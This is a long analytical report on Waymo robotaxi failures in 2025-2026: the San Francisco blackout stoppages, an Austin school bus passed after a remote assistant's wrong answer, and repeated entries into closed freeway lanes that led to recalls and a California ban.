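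Not all of the 1,593 stoppages happened at dark signals. Waymo says the total includes cars held up by heavy traffic, erratic drivers, crowded merges or a stationary vehicle ahead, and that only an expert review of each case could show whether the car needed help. These are fair reasons to think the total overstates the problem with signals. But it leaves out every halt of less than two minutes, and a car stopped in the middle of a junction for 90 seconds can hold up a lot of traffic.

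Waymo's preferred figure comes from its 23 December blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which says that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, there would have been about one stoppage for every four crossings, and the true rate must be lower. The post does not say how many crossings followed a confirmation check or how long the cars waited first. A car that stood for ten minutes and then drove on could count as both a stoppage and a successful crossing.

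In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. The rest, at most 63 cases by that percentage, ended in retrieval. KQED reports 62 retrievals, citing a Waymo spokesperson, and SFCTA reports at least 63. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents. The city considers its own count too low because emergency crews have more urgent work than filing reports.

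The commission also asked how long the stoppages lasted. Waymo gave no durations in its filing and described the remote assistants' response times only as "longer than typical". Every stoppage lasted at least two minutes, so the cars must have stood still for at least 53 hours in total, and possibly several times that. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives again declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

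Waymo at first refused to disclose even the number of stoppages. At a conference on 9 January, recorded in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026), its lawyer Jack Stoddard called the figure a trade secret. He argued that someone could combine it with a map of the dark signals to work out how heavily Waymo uses its fleet. Three weeks later the company voluntarily disclosed the total, but still claimed confidentiality for its regular reports. As a result, SFMTA has no access to detailed data on where the cars stopped and for how long.

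According to the city's records, one vehicle of the public transport system, Muni, lost 41 minutes behind a stalled Waymo car, about as long as the ambulance did. These are the worst cases in the records, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical wait was. The city counted 42 separate incidents with automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one automated vehicle, and seven involved blocked Muni vehicles.

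Dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's first-responder line. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The dispatch centre received 3,978 emergency calls that day, about 40% more than usual, so it could hardly spare staff to wait on hold. A state law due to take effect in July 2026 would require companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

### Why so many cars stopped

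Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars. Stoddard told the commission that the company had deliberately biased its vehicles towards asking for confirmation and that this had worked in smaller outages. The policy makes sense for a small fleet, because when a single signal fails, the check takes a few seconds of one person's time and guards against a car entering a junction by mistake. By December 2025 Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles, according to the Reuters report *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), and they were still following the early policy.

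A control centre can serve a large fleet with few people because cars usually need help at different times. Oddly placed cones, for example, affect only the cars near them. A blackout gives hundreds of cars a reason to request help within the same hour, and the roughly 70 remote assistants on duty also have to serve Waymo's other cities. Once requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them, each new request has to wait for the ones before it.

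A Waymo vehicle can often keep moving while it waits for an answer from a remote assistant, but Waymo says that at dark signals its cars wait until the assistant responds. Tesla's cars in San Francisco had human drivers on board who could decide on the spot whether to proceed, and the company told the commission that its rides continued without interruption.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, questions whether such a wait is compatible with full automation. J3016 also sorts automated driving into levels. At level 3 the system may rely on a person to take over, while at level 4 it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a vehicle that simply pauses in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. For four years he has pushed to add a minimum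 requirement to the definition of minimal risk condition, so that stopping anywhere would no longer qualify.

The stopped cars then made the junctions harder for everyone else. Waymo accepts that they contributed to the congestion, and it names congestion and erratic driving among the causes of stoppages. One stopped robotaxi could therefore lead to another. It lengthens the queue and other drivers swerve around it, so the next robotaxi arrives at a more confusing junction and is more likely to stop or ask for help. No published data show how strong this effect was, and ordinary traffic could account for much of the evening's disorder. But the cars did bunch together. A Mission District resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his flat and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

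Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others in the pictures from that Saturday. This matters for the order in which remote assistants answer requests. Suppose three robotaxis are lined up at a dark signal and the third gets its answer first. It has permission to go but can't move, and by the time the road ahead is clear, the traffic may have changed enough that it has to request assistance again. It would have been better to answer the first car first, but a system that treats each vehicle separately can't determine that order.

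Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith speculated that companies have poor methods for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that this can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. He also suggested that the mobile network might have failed, or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Waymo's blog post confirmed a backlog but did not say how the company had prioritized the requests. Waymo has since told the city that it is setting up a form of triage for operational problems, which gives some support to Smith's suspicion about sorting.

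### Too many questions or too little help

Waymo attributes the problem to a cautious policy combined with an unusually large blackout, and its main remedy is to have the cars ask for confirmation less often. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, similarly says in the *Chronicle*'s report that allowing the cars to proceed without the extra confirmation could have resolved the jams.

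Koopman disagrees about where the fault lies. He called the event an "operational management failure" and told Fortune that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He said the company could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

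The timeline mostly supports Koopman. Waymo took 55 minutes to suspend service after the requests surged. By then its own facilities had been without power for about three hours, and dispatchers had been calling for nearly as long. Waymo's representatives said at the March hearing that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic, and that cancelling trips in progress would have left riders short of their destinations. PG&E's estimates are a reasonable excuse for continuing service during the afternoon, but a weaker one once the cars were stuck. The concern about stranding riders doesn't explain why Waymo kept accepting new bookings, since it could have stopped those and still completed the trips under way.

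Even if the company had suspended service at 5 pm, hundreds of cars would still have had to cross dark junctions to get off the streets, with a backlog already forming. Koopman's remedy works best if the company acts before requests surge, so it needs a warning.

During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder line five times and spent 38 minutes on the telephone without an effective response, according to SFMTA. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. The company calls the December blackout a novel challenge for its fleet. That may be true of the dark signals, but the problem with the first-responder line had already occurred in June.

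### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. This addresses the late suspension, provided someone is ready to act on the alert. The company had also added a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there would treat dark signals as expected and send fewer requests.

Marking a region as without power should help the car tell a dead signal from a hidden one, because during a district-wide power failure a signal that shows no light is much more likely to be dead. It helps the car much less in predicting whether a driver on the cross street will stop. The car also requests fewer checks, and when it skips one, nobody corrects it if it has misread the scene.

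The staffing changes are harder to assess. Cooper told the hearing that Waymo had improved its ability to add people during major incidents, but he could not say how many. Waymo has also given more training to the staff who answer the first-responder line. When supervisors asked about the small number of remote assistants and the location of some of them in the Philippines, Jain replied that location "had no implications" for the outage. He added that Waymo analyses demand in detail and can increase the supply of assistants accordingly, but if it could already do so in December, that did not prevent the backlog.

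The fire and emergency management departments want to send "avoid this area" messages directly to the software in Waymo's cars, so that a robotaxi would stay away from a fire like the one near Grant Avenue. Cooper said he could not promise this at the hearing.

Waymo and the city also disagree about whether the state should act. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current rulemaking should address. SFMTA wants every company to have an emergency plan that matches the size of its fleet, to test the plan in exercises with public agencies when they ask, and to give local authorities the number, duration and location of stoppages on request. The city's argument is more about future fleets than about December, since the same blackout would be a much bigger problem with several times as many robotaxis.

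Koopman told Reuters that regulators would be derelict if they saw a company mishandle a blackout and did not ask for proof that it could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and cut mobile connections as well as power, and extra remote assistants would not help a car that could not connect to them.

There is little public evidence of how the changes work in practice. San Francisco reported in its filing that there were further stoppages in the days after 20 December, while parts of the city still had no power, but Waymo was only beginning to update its cars then. A proper test would be another large blackout, with published figures for requests and waiting times. Waymo was readier to stop early in November 2026, when it announced a pause in Bay Area rides before a forecast storm, as reported in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026). That is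 close to what Koopman recommended, but pausing rides doesn't test whether the cars now handle dark signals any better.

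## A wrong answer about a stopped school bus

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars waited too long for answers. About three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, a remote assistant answered a Waymo car's question incorrectly, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating the incident (case HWY26FH007). The NTSB can recommend safety changes but cannot enforce them (Lung and Carlson, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, 2026).

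### Six vehicles on East Oltorf Street

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the order of events, based partly on video. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an Austin Independent School District bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms, hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. Texas law required drivers to stop. The street has two through lanes in each direction, an extra eastbound lane for left turns and no central divider. The speed limit is 35 miles per hour. The morning was clear and dry, and it was full daylight.

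The empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction in the left eastbound through lane and was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The stationary Waymo sent its request, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth passenger vehicle went by in the eastbound lane to its right. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, as did a passenger vehicle behind it, and nobody was hit.

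The NTSB has not said how many seconds passed between the question and the answer, nor has it explained the mistake, and its account may change. The investigation also covers a Waymo car that passed a bus on a special-needs route two days later. Another passing on 25 March also drew the agency's attention, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The NTSB's work could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so a finding on the cause may not come before 2027.

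Waymo could have described the case before the NTSB did. Senator Markey had asked each company about any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. In a letter dated five weeks after the Austin incident, and two weeks before the NTSB published its account, Waymo declined to answer that question, citing commercial confidentiality. The cameras on the bus could record the car stopping and driving off, but they could not show that somebody in Michigan had told it the signals were off.

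### The passings that led to the recall

Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier because its cars were passing stopped school buses, though the cause was different. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, had opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a media report about one car. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how that car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it close to children getting off, and turned left around it.

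Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes a group of these passings to a conflict between two behaviours. Waymo's cars are supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, but also to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and drove on to clear the road.

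The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a correction that stops the ADS from putting the second behaviour ahead of the first. It filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the new software by then. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

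The recall report does not cover remote assistance. The car on East Oltorf Street used the same generation of ADS, and by Waymo's dates it should have had the correction for about two months. It correctly stopped at first, before anyone else, and waited until it received an answer. The two faults would look much the same to a bus driver, because in both the car stops or slows and then goes too early.

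There may be a third fault, in which the car misses the bus's signals altogether and so has no reason to send a request. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that the recall explanation does not match the videos, many of which show cars that never visibly stopped or even slowed. A car that passes without slowing has probably not calculated that it is blocking the bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to the software fault, while the Austin district had documented at least 19 passings by the time of the recall, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Not every passing leads to a citation, so the difference is only weak evidence of another fault.

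Vehicles kept passing stopped school buses after the correction. By late January 2026 the Austin count had reached 23, and schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA intends to find out what caused the later incidents. The cause matters because correcting the "keep out of the way" behaviour could not have prevented a wrong answer from a remote assistant in Michigan.

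Waymo argues more broadly that its cars handle school buses better than people do. The company told CBS News that its cars safely encounter thousands of school buses every week, and that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. Five other vehicles also broke the law on East Oltorf Street within a short time, which gives Waymo's argument some support. But human drivers vastly outnumber robotaxis, so the raw counts don't show which group is safer. A fair comparison would require knowing how often each group met a stopped bus, and NHTSA asked Waymo for its own count in December 2025.

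### What the vehicle can and cannot reject

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office concluded that the Austin case casts doubt on this assurance and asked why the car followed the advice.

Much of the explanation is that the assistant gave the car a different kind of advice from the kind the companies usually describe. Waymo wrote to Markey that its ADS is designed to refuse unsafe "path suggestions". The software can check a suggested path against the objects its sensors detect, as with the cyclist in Waymo's video, but the assistant in Austin suggested no path. The lane past the bus was physically free, as the vehicle that had just used the neighbouring lane showed. Driving along it was illegal only because of what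 the bus's signals meant.

The school bus's stop arms stayed out the whole time, so no change in the scene could have led the ADS to discard the answer as out of date.

A short calculation shows why a veto is weak here. Let p be the probability, from the vehicle's own sensors, that the signals are active, and let e be the share of such questions that assistants get wrong, assumed equal for both answers. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active after all is

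p × e ÷ (p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e))

With invented values of 60% for p and 2% for e, the result is 0.012 ÷ 0.404, or about 3%. The vehicle's initial estimate favoured "active", but a single "No" from a usually reliable person almost rules it out. For the estimate to still favour "active" after a "No", p would have to be above 98%, and a vehicle with an estimate that high would hardly need to ask.

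The exception is a request that Waymo's ADS sends only as an extra check, because a car with a clear reading of the stop arms could reasonably overrule an assistant who contradicts it. The NTSB does not report the ADS's confidence level in this case, so the ADS may still have had good evidence and given it too little weight.

As Waymo notes in its recall report about the earlier passings, the car could still detect a child in the road and brake. But children can step out from places the sensors cannot see, and the car may not be able to stop in time. On 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, apparently with no school bus involved. Blad quotes Waymo's account that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour. It still hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says, based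 on its model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. Even if that is right, automatic braking reduces the harm from passing a school bus but is not a substitute for waiting.

### Why the assistant may have answered "No"

Markey's office asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither explanation is likely. Waymo's assistants without American licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. Waymo says the connection to its American centres typically takes about 150 milliseconds each way. The bus displayed its signals throughout, so even video several seconds old would have shown them. A connection problem could have misled the assistant only if the picture had frozen or badly degraded, and the NTSB does not report that.

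Unsuitable eyesight or a complete lack of training is also unlikely to explain the wrong answer. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, and its training before certification includes simulations built from recorded events.

The scene itself was misleading. The assistant had not seen the bus pull up and put out its stop arms, and the video probably showed traffic moving past it. Four vehicles had gone by before the answer, and to someone who has just joined the scene, moving traffic suggests that nobody is required to stop. Three of the four used the lane between the Waymo and the bus and could have briefly hidden the stop arms from the car's cameras. Flashing lights are also easier to miss in a brief look than steady ones. The assistant could have rewound the video to check, which would have taken a few more seconds.

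Waymo measures its assistants on both correctness and handling time, which gives them a reason to answer quickly. It also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately for a mistake, which should encourage care. An outsider cannot tell which incentive is stronger. Even a severe penalty gives an assistant no reason to look again if they are sure that the bus is inactive.

The wording of the question could also have contributed, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "No" could mean that it is some other bus, that it is a school bus with its signals off, or that the assistant can't see any signals from this angle. The first two meanings would justify driving on and the third is a reason to keep waiting, but the car receives the same answer for all three. Another known concern with confirmation checks is that people tend to agree with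 a question that already names the expected answer, but this can't explain the Austin case, because "yes" would have been correct.

NHTSA had asked about this part of the process before the mistake happened. In its letter of 3 December 2025, it told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which the ADS or an assistant decides that a car may proceed. It also asked how Waymo designs and changes the interface its assistants use, and requested video of any remote assistance in the incidents under investigation.

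### Remedies and what they cost

Waymo could split the question in two, asking the assistant first whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus and then whether any red light is flashing or any stop arm is out. This would take a little longer, but the assistant would have to look specifically for the stop arm. The ADS could also compare each answer with its own sensor readings. If the sensors had detected something like a stop arm and the assistant reported none, the disagreement would be about one visible object, and the car could stay where it was until the two agreed.

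An "unsure" button would let the assistant report a blocked view without guessing. It would work only if pressing it did not count against the assistant's handling time, or assistants would learn to avoid it. Too many "unsure" answers would leave cars standing in traffic, as in San Francisco. At a school bus, though, the car has already stopped where the law requires it to, and the wait ends when the bus retracts its stop arms.

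That difference in harm is also a reason to require more evidence for a "no" than for a "yes". A false "yes" makes the car wait unnecessarily, whereas a false "no" sends it past children. Suppose Waymo considered an illegal passing 100 times as bad as an unnecessary wait. The car should then move only if the probability of active signals is below about 1%. In the invented example above, a single "No" lowered that probability only to 3%, so one person's answer would not be enough for the car to proceed.

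A second assistant could provide the missing confidence. If both assistants had a 2% error rate and their errors were independent, two answers of "No" would leave a probability of about 0.06% that "No" was wrong. The real gain would be smaller, because both people would see the same passing traffic through the same cameras, so their errors would not be independent. A second opinion would also at least double the staff time for each such question, and the car would wait longer if no second person were free. Waymo could limit the extra work and waiting by asking for a second opinion only when the first answer would allow the car to pass.

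Better knowledge of local law would be of limited help in this case. The assistant in Michigan was asked what the bus was displaying and did not have to apply Texas law, and a person who knew the law perfectly could still have missed the lights. Legal training matters more if a company asks "may the vehicle proceed?", because the assistant must then judge both the scene and the rule. School bus rules vary between American states, for example on when oncoming traffic has to stop, and NHTSA asked Waymo whether its cars' behaviour varies from place to place. Familiarity with local buses may be more useful than legal knowledge. Waymo met the Austin school district in December 2025 to review data collection on different light patterns, according to Lung and Carlson, and examples from that work could train assistants as well as software.

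Companies also differ in how they respond to a mistake. Waymo's response, immediate decertification followed by remedial training, corrects the individual assistant. Aurora told Markey that it investigates how a human error occurred and may change its tools or procedures. Waymo's approach is adequate if the Austin assistant was careless. But if the question's wording or the camera view misled the assistant, the next person asked the same question could make the same mistake, and Aurora's approach is more likely to prevent it.

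The Austin school district proposed a much simpler measure, which was for Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. It asked Waymo to do this in November 2025, and a district spokesperson told CBS News that the company had refused. The district repeated the request in January. Waymo would have to give up rides on school mornings and afternoons, even far from any bus route. But the measure doesn't depend on anyone reading a video correctly, and it would have kept the empty car away from East Oltorf Street at 7:55 that morning.

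## Closed freeway lanes in California, 2026

In 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The public record does not show whether any of them requested remote assistance, as the Waymo car in Austin did when it stopped for the school bus. These incidents are the best documented candidates for an unrecognised situation, in which the ADS detects nothing unusual. Better training for remote assistants cannot help in such a situation because they receive no request.

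Waymo opened its freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, noted that collisions are more severe at freeway speed and that construction and police activity can differ on freeways. A year later, California banned the cars from its freeways, giving construction and police activity as its reasons.

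### The spring incidents and the June recall

The first incidents in the record happened in Phoenix. Waymo's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identify and respond to closures.

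On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. The pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to SFist (2026).

Passenger Elliot Slade and his fiancée were on their way home to San Francisco in May when their car drove through a construction zone with police chasing it. Slade recalled construction signs and flashing lights, and said the car "sped up", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. Speeding up would make sense if the software had missed the closure, because a closed lane is usually empty, but a passenger can't tell what the software had detected.

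Waymo decided on 8 June to recall the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. It installed new software between 16 and 29 June and told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. News reports give later dates. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) says the cars returned in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says they returned first in Phoenix, on 29 July. The 25 June date may refer to driving without paying passengers, but Waymo does not explain it in its filing.

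### Two errors at a row of cones

Waymo left the field for the defect's cause empty on NHTSA's form. Its only explanation is in the defect description, where it wrote that a car may enter a construction zone at speed because it inappropriately prioritises avoiding other freeway hazards, because it fails to recognise the zone, or both. The simplified sketch below shows how each error could send a car through the cones.

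```
                    direction of travel -->
 ______________________________________________________________
  left lane
 - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - -
  middle lane                      [car]   [lorry]
 - - - - - - - - - - - - o - - - - o - - - - o - - - - o - - -
  right lane        o                                  [crew]
 _______________o______________________________________________
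                 taper             row of cones
```

A crew has closed the right lane. The cones first form a taper, a diagonal line that moves traffic out of the lane, and then a row along the lane marking. The gaps in the row are wide enough for a car to change lanes between two cones. The automated vehicle's stored map still shows three open lanes because the operator mapped the road before the crew arrived.

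A car's sensors may detect every cone as a small object to avoid, while its software fails to recognise that the cones together mark the boundary of a work zone. The taper is the clearest clue, but other traffic may have hidden it from a car in the middle lane. Past the taper, the car detects a few separate objects beside an empty lane that its map shows as open, so it can avoid all of them and still end up among the workers.

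In the other error, the car may have recognised the cones, but something else takes priority. Suppose the lorry ahead brakes suddenly, and the car can either brake hard or move into the right lane, which is closed. Many planning systems give each option a penalty and choose the option with the lowest. In an invented example, hard braking has a penalty of 30 and entering a closed lane has a penalty of 100. If the software estimates only a 20% probability that the right lane is closed, the expected penalty for moving right is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the car drives between the cones.

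The example also shows how the two errors can combine. The software gave the closure too low a probability, and the penalty for entering a closed lane was also too low. Correcting either error would make the car brake behind the lorry. If the software put the probability of a closure at 90%, moving right would have a penalty of 90. If the penalty for entering a closed lane were 1,000, even a 20% probability would raise the penalty for moving right to 200.

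Waymo's June software improved the recognition of freeway construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in such a zone, which limits the harm if the first two changes fail.

The priority error resembles the fault behind the school bus recall of December 2025, in which a sensible rule also took precedence over a more important one. Such faults are hard to find by testing one behaviour at a time because they appear only when both rules apply.

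Waymo does not say how many of the seven Bay Area cars made each error. It attributes all six Phoenix events to cars that did not recognise the ramp closure signs.

### Whether any car asked for help

Neither version of the recall report mentions a request for remote assistance, before or after a car entered a closed lane. The original, which Waymo submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, does not mention remote assistance at all. Waymo's and the state's later statements to journalists about the November incidents don't mention a request either. So there may have been no requests, some may have come too late, or an assistant may have answered and the car may have driven on.

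If a car's software classifies the closed lane as open, nothing prompts it to request assistance. If it detects the cones but gives them too little weight, it might register some uncertainty. Even then, it already has a preferred option and would send a request only if engineers had set it to check such choices with a person. At freeway speed, there may be no time for that check.

When a car doesn't ask for help, the control centre has to learn of the problem from a passenger, the police or an automatic check, such as comparing the car's route with a list of planned roadworks. This comparison doesn't depend on the car's view of the scene, so it can work even if the software misreads every cone. In the amended report of 2 July, Waymo says it has made operational changes that "better identify and mitigate potential entry into pre-planned construction zones". These changes should help with closures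 like those in Phoenix if the road agency's list is accurate and the crew works where and when scheduled, but they don't help with emergency closures.

A second check could alert the rest of the fleet when one car enters a closure. All the cars run much the same software, so a closure that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. If several cars entered the same closure, an alert after the first could have kept the others away. The report does not give the times or exact locations, so the number of entries an alert would have prevented is unknown.

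The amended report mentions remote assistance once, where Waymo says its changes "enable more Remote Assistance capability" after a car has entered a freeway construction zone. Waymo does not describe what an assistant can now do. An assistant might find a way back into traffic or tell the car where to wait, but only after the car is inside the closure and someone or something has noticed it there.

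### The November incidents

Cars were again entering closed lanes by autumn, despite the new software. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) takes both dates from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars.

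There were probably more cases than these. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) says Waymo's November recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. AutoSpies is a car news site with a mocking tone, and its figures are second-hand. If the figures are right, cars were still entering closed lanes three days after the I-280 incident, and at least 24 cases are on record for the year.

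The manoeuvre on I-280 is called a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so nobody can pass. This opens an empty stretch of road ahead, where crews can remove debris or deal with a crash. The California Highway Patrol was clearing debris on 6 November.

A traffic break is harder to recognise than a lane closure because it has no cones or signs, isn't on any list of planned roadworks, and moves. The patrol car occupies only one lane at a time, so the others look free. An ADS that predicts the patrol car's path as it would any other vehicle's may treat it as a slow car that keeps changing lanes, with room to overtake. The police have cleared the road ahead, which may lead the ADS to rate overtaking as safer.

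A video of the incident shows the Waymo overtaking the waiting vehicles and trying to pass the police, using its turn signal during one attempt. According to AutoSpies, it briefly used the shoulder. Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to block the car's path before it stayed back, and that the Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident. This does not show whether the car contacted a remote assistant, because the Highway Patrol was describing only its own communication with the company.

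The turn signal suggests that the software was carrying out an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre. That would fit a failure to recognise the situation, though a car can also signal while it waits for advice. Hogan says he was confused the first time he met a traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car without needing to know what the officers were doing. An ADS could follow a similar rule and never overtake a police car that is weaving with its lights on, without requesting remote assistance.

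Waymo's June software improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but the company said this improvement applies when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The debris on I-280 may not have triggered that detection, in which case the car could have had the update and not used it.

Hogan doubts that the car would have hit anything serious, because Waymo's vehicles are good at avoiding collisions. But he considers it dangerous for a robotaxi to drive down a road that police or workers believe is closed. People who rely on a closure may step into a lane without looking, and then only the car's braking and steering can protect them.

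### Asking for help at freeway speed

On a city street, a car that is unsure about a row of cones can slow down or stop while it waits for remote assistance. On a freeway at 65 miles per hour, it would travel about 290 metres during even a ten-second wait, compared with about 110 metres at 25 miles per hour. It could pass the whole taper and reach the crew before anyone replied.

Slowing down gains time, but it takes longer at freeway speeds. With moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 140 metres from 65, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour that first becomes uncertain 100 metres before a closure cannot stop comfortably in time, so it has to brake hard or choose a lane on its own.

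The car may also have nowhere safe to stop. Roadworks may take up the shoulder, and some bridges and ramps have none. A car that stops in a live lane obstructs drivers arriving at full speed, who may not expect it and may not be able to change lanes. Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road would take almost two minutes to move it 100 metres at 2 miles per hour. Slowing without stopping can also be unsafe. Waymo recalled cars in May 2026 because on higher-speed roads they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane they had detected, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

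A request can still work on a freeway if the car can drive safely while it waits. In the sketch above, a car in the middle lane can ask whether the right lane is closed and stay where it is, so a late answer makes almost no difference. But a car already in the right lane, with the taper just ahead, has to merge whether or not an answer arrives. The request is therefore most useful at the first warning sign, and the Phoenix cars missed such signs.

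The braking lorry leaves even less time for remote help. The car has perhaps a second or two to choose between braking and changing lanes, which is too short for a person even to look at the video. If the software ranks moving into the closed lane above braking, only better software can prevent the mistake. A remote assistant can at best help the car leave the closure afterwards.

### The ban and Waymo's response

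On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways under rules adopted in April that gave it the power to restrict part of a company's operations. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets the same day, Kelety reports, although both measures became widely known only on 17 November. The pause affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

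A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people and equipment were present (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The department stressed that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents of 18 May. This repetition is the strongest part of its case because it makes bad luck a less likely explanation. The company had found a fault, changed the software and returned to the freeway, and its cars then did much the same thing.

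Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions" and that it had restricted freeway driving elsewhere to evaluate its performance. Its service on ordinary streets continued, with more than half a million trips a week. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) also quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and claiming 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

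The absence of injuries is only weak evidence that the closures were safe to enter, because crews often work in only part of a closed lane and a car can drive through many closures before it meets somebody. The overall crash figures are similarly limited, because nearly all the miles they cover were driven on open roads. To judge whether the incidents were isolated, readers would need to know how many freeway closures Waymo's cars passed correctly, and the company has not given that number in its public statements.

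On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall for the closed-lane problem and a separate one for junctions where officers direct traffic by hand. It announced both the next day. The company said that in "unusual circumstances" a car may enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It again reported no collisions or injuries from these events, and it kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy. AutoSpies puts the recall at 4,488 vehicles, including those with the sixth-generation ADS, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth generation.

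Waymo's description is broader than the one it gave in June, because a lane can be closed without a construction zone. The company has not said publicly whether the June corrections failed or whether the cars met circumstances that those corrections did not cover. Waymo needs to improve cone recognition further if it is still unreliable, or make the software detect other kinds of closure if the June version looked for construction zones and missed the rest.

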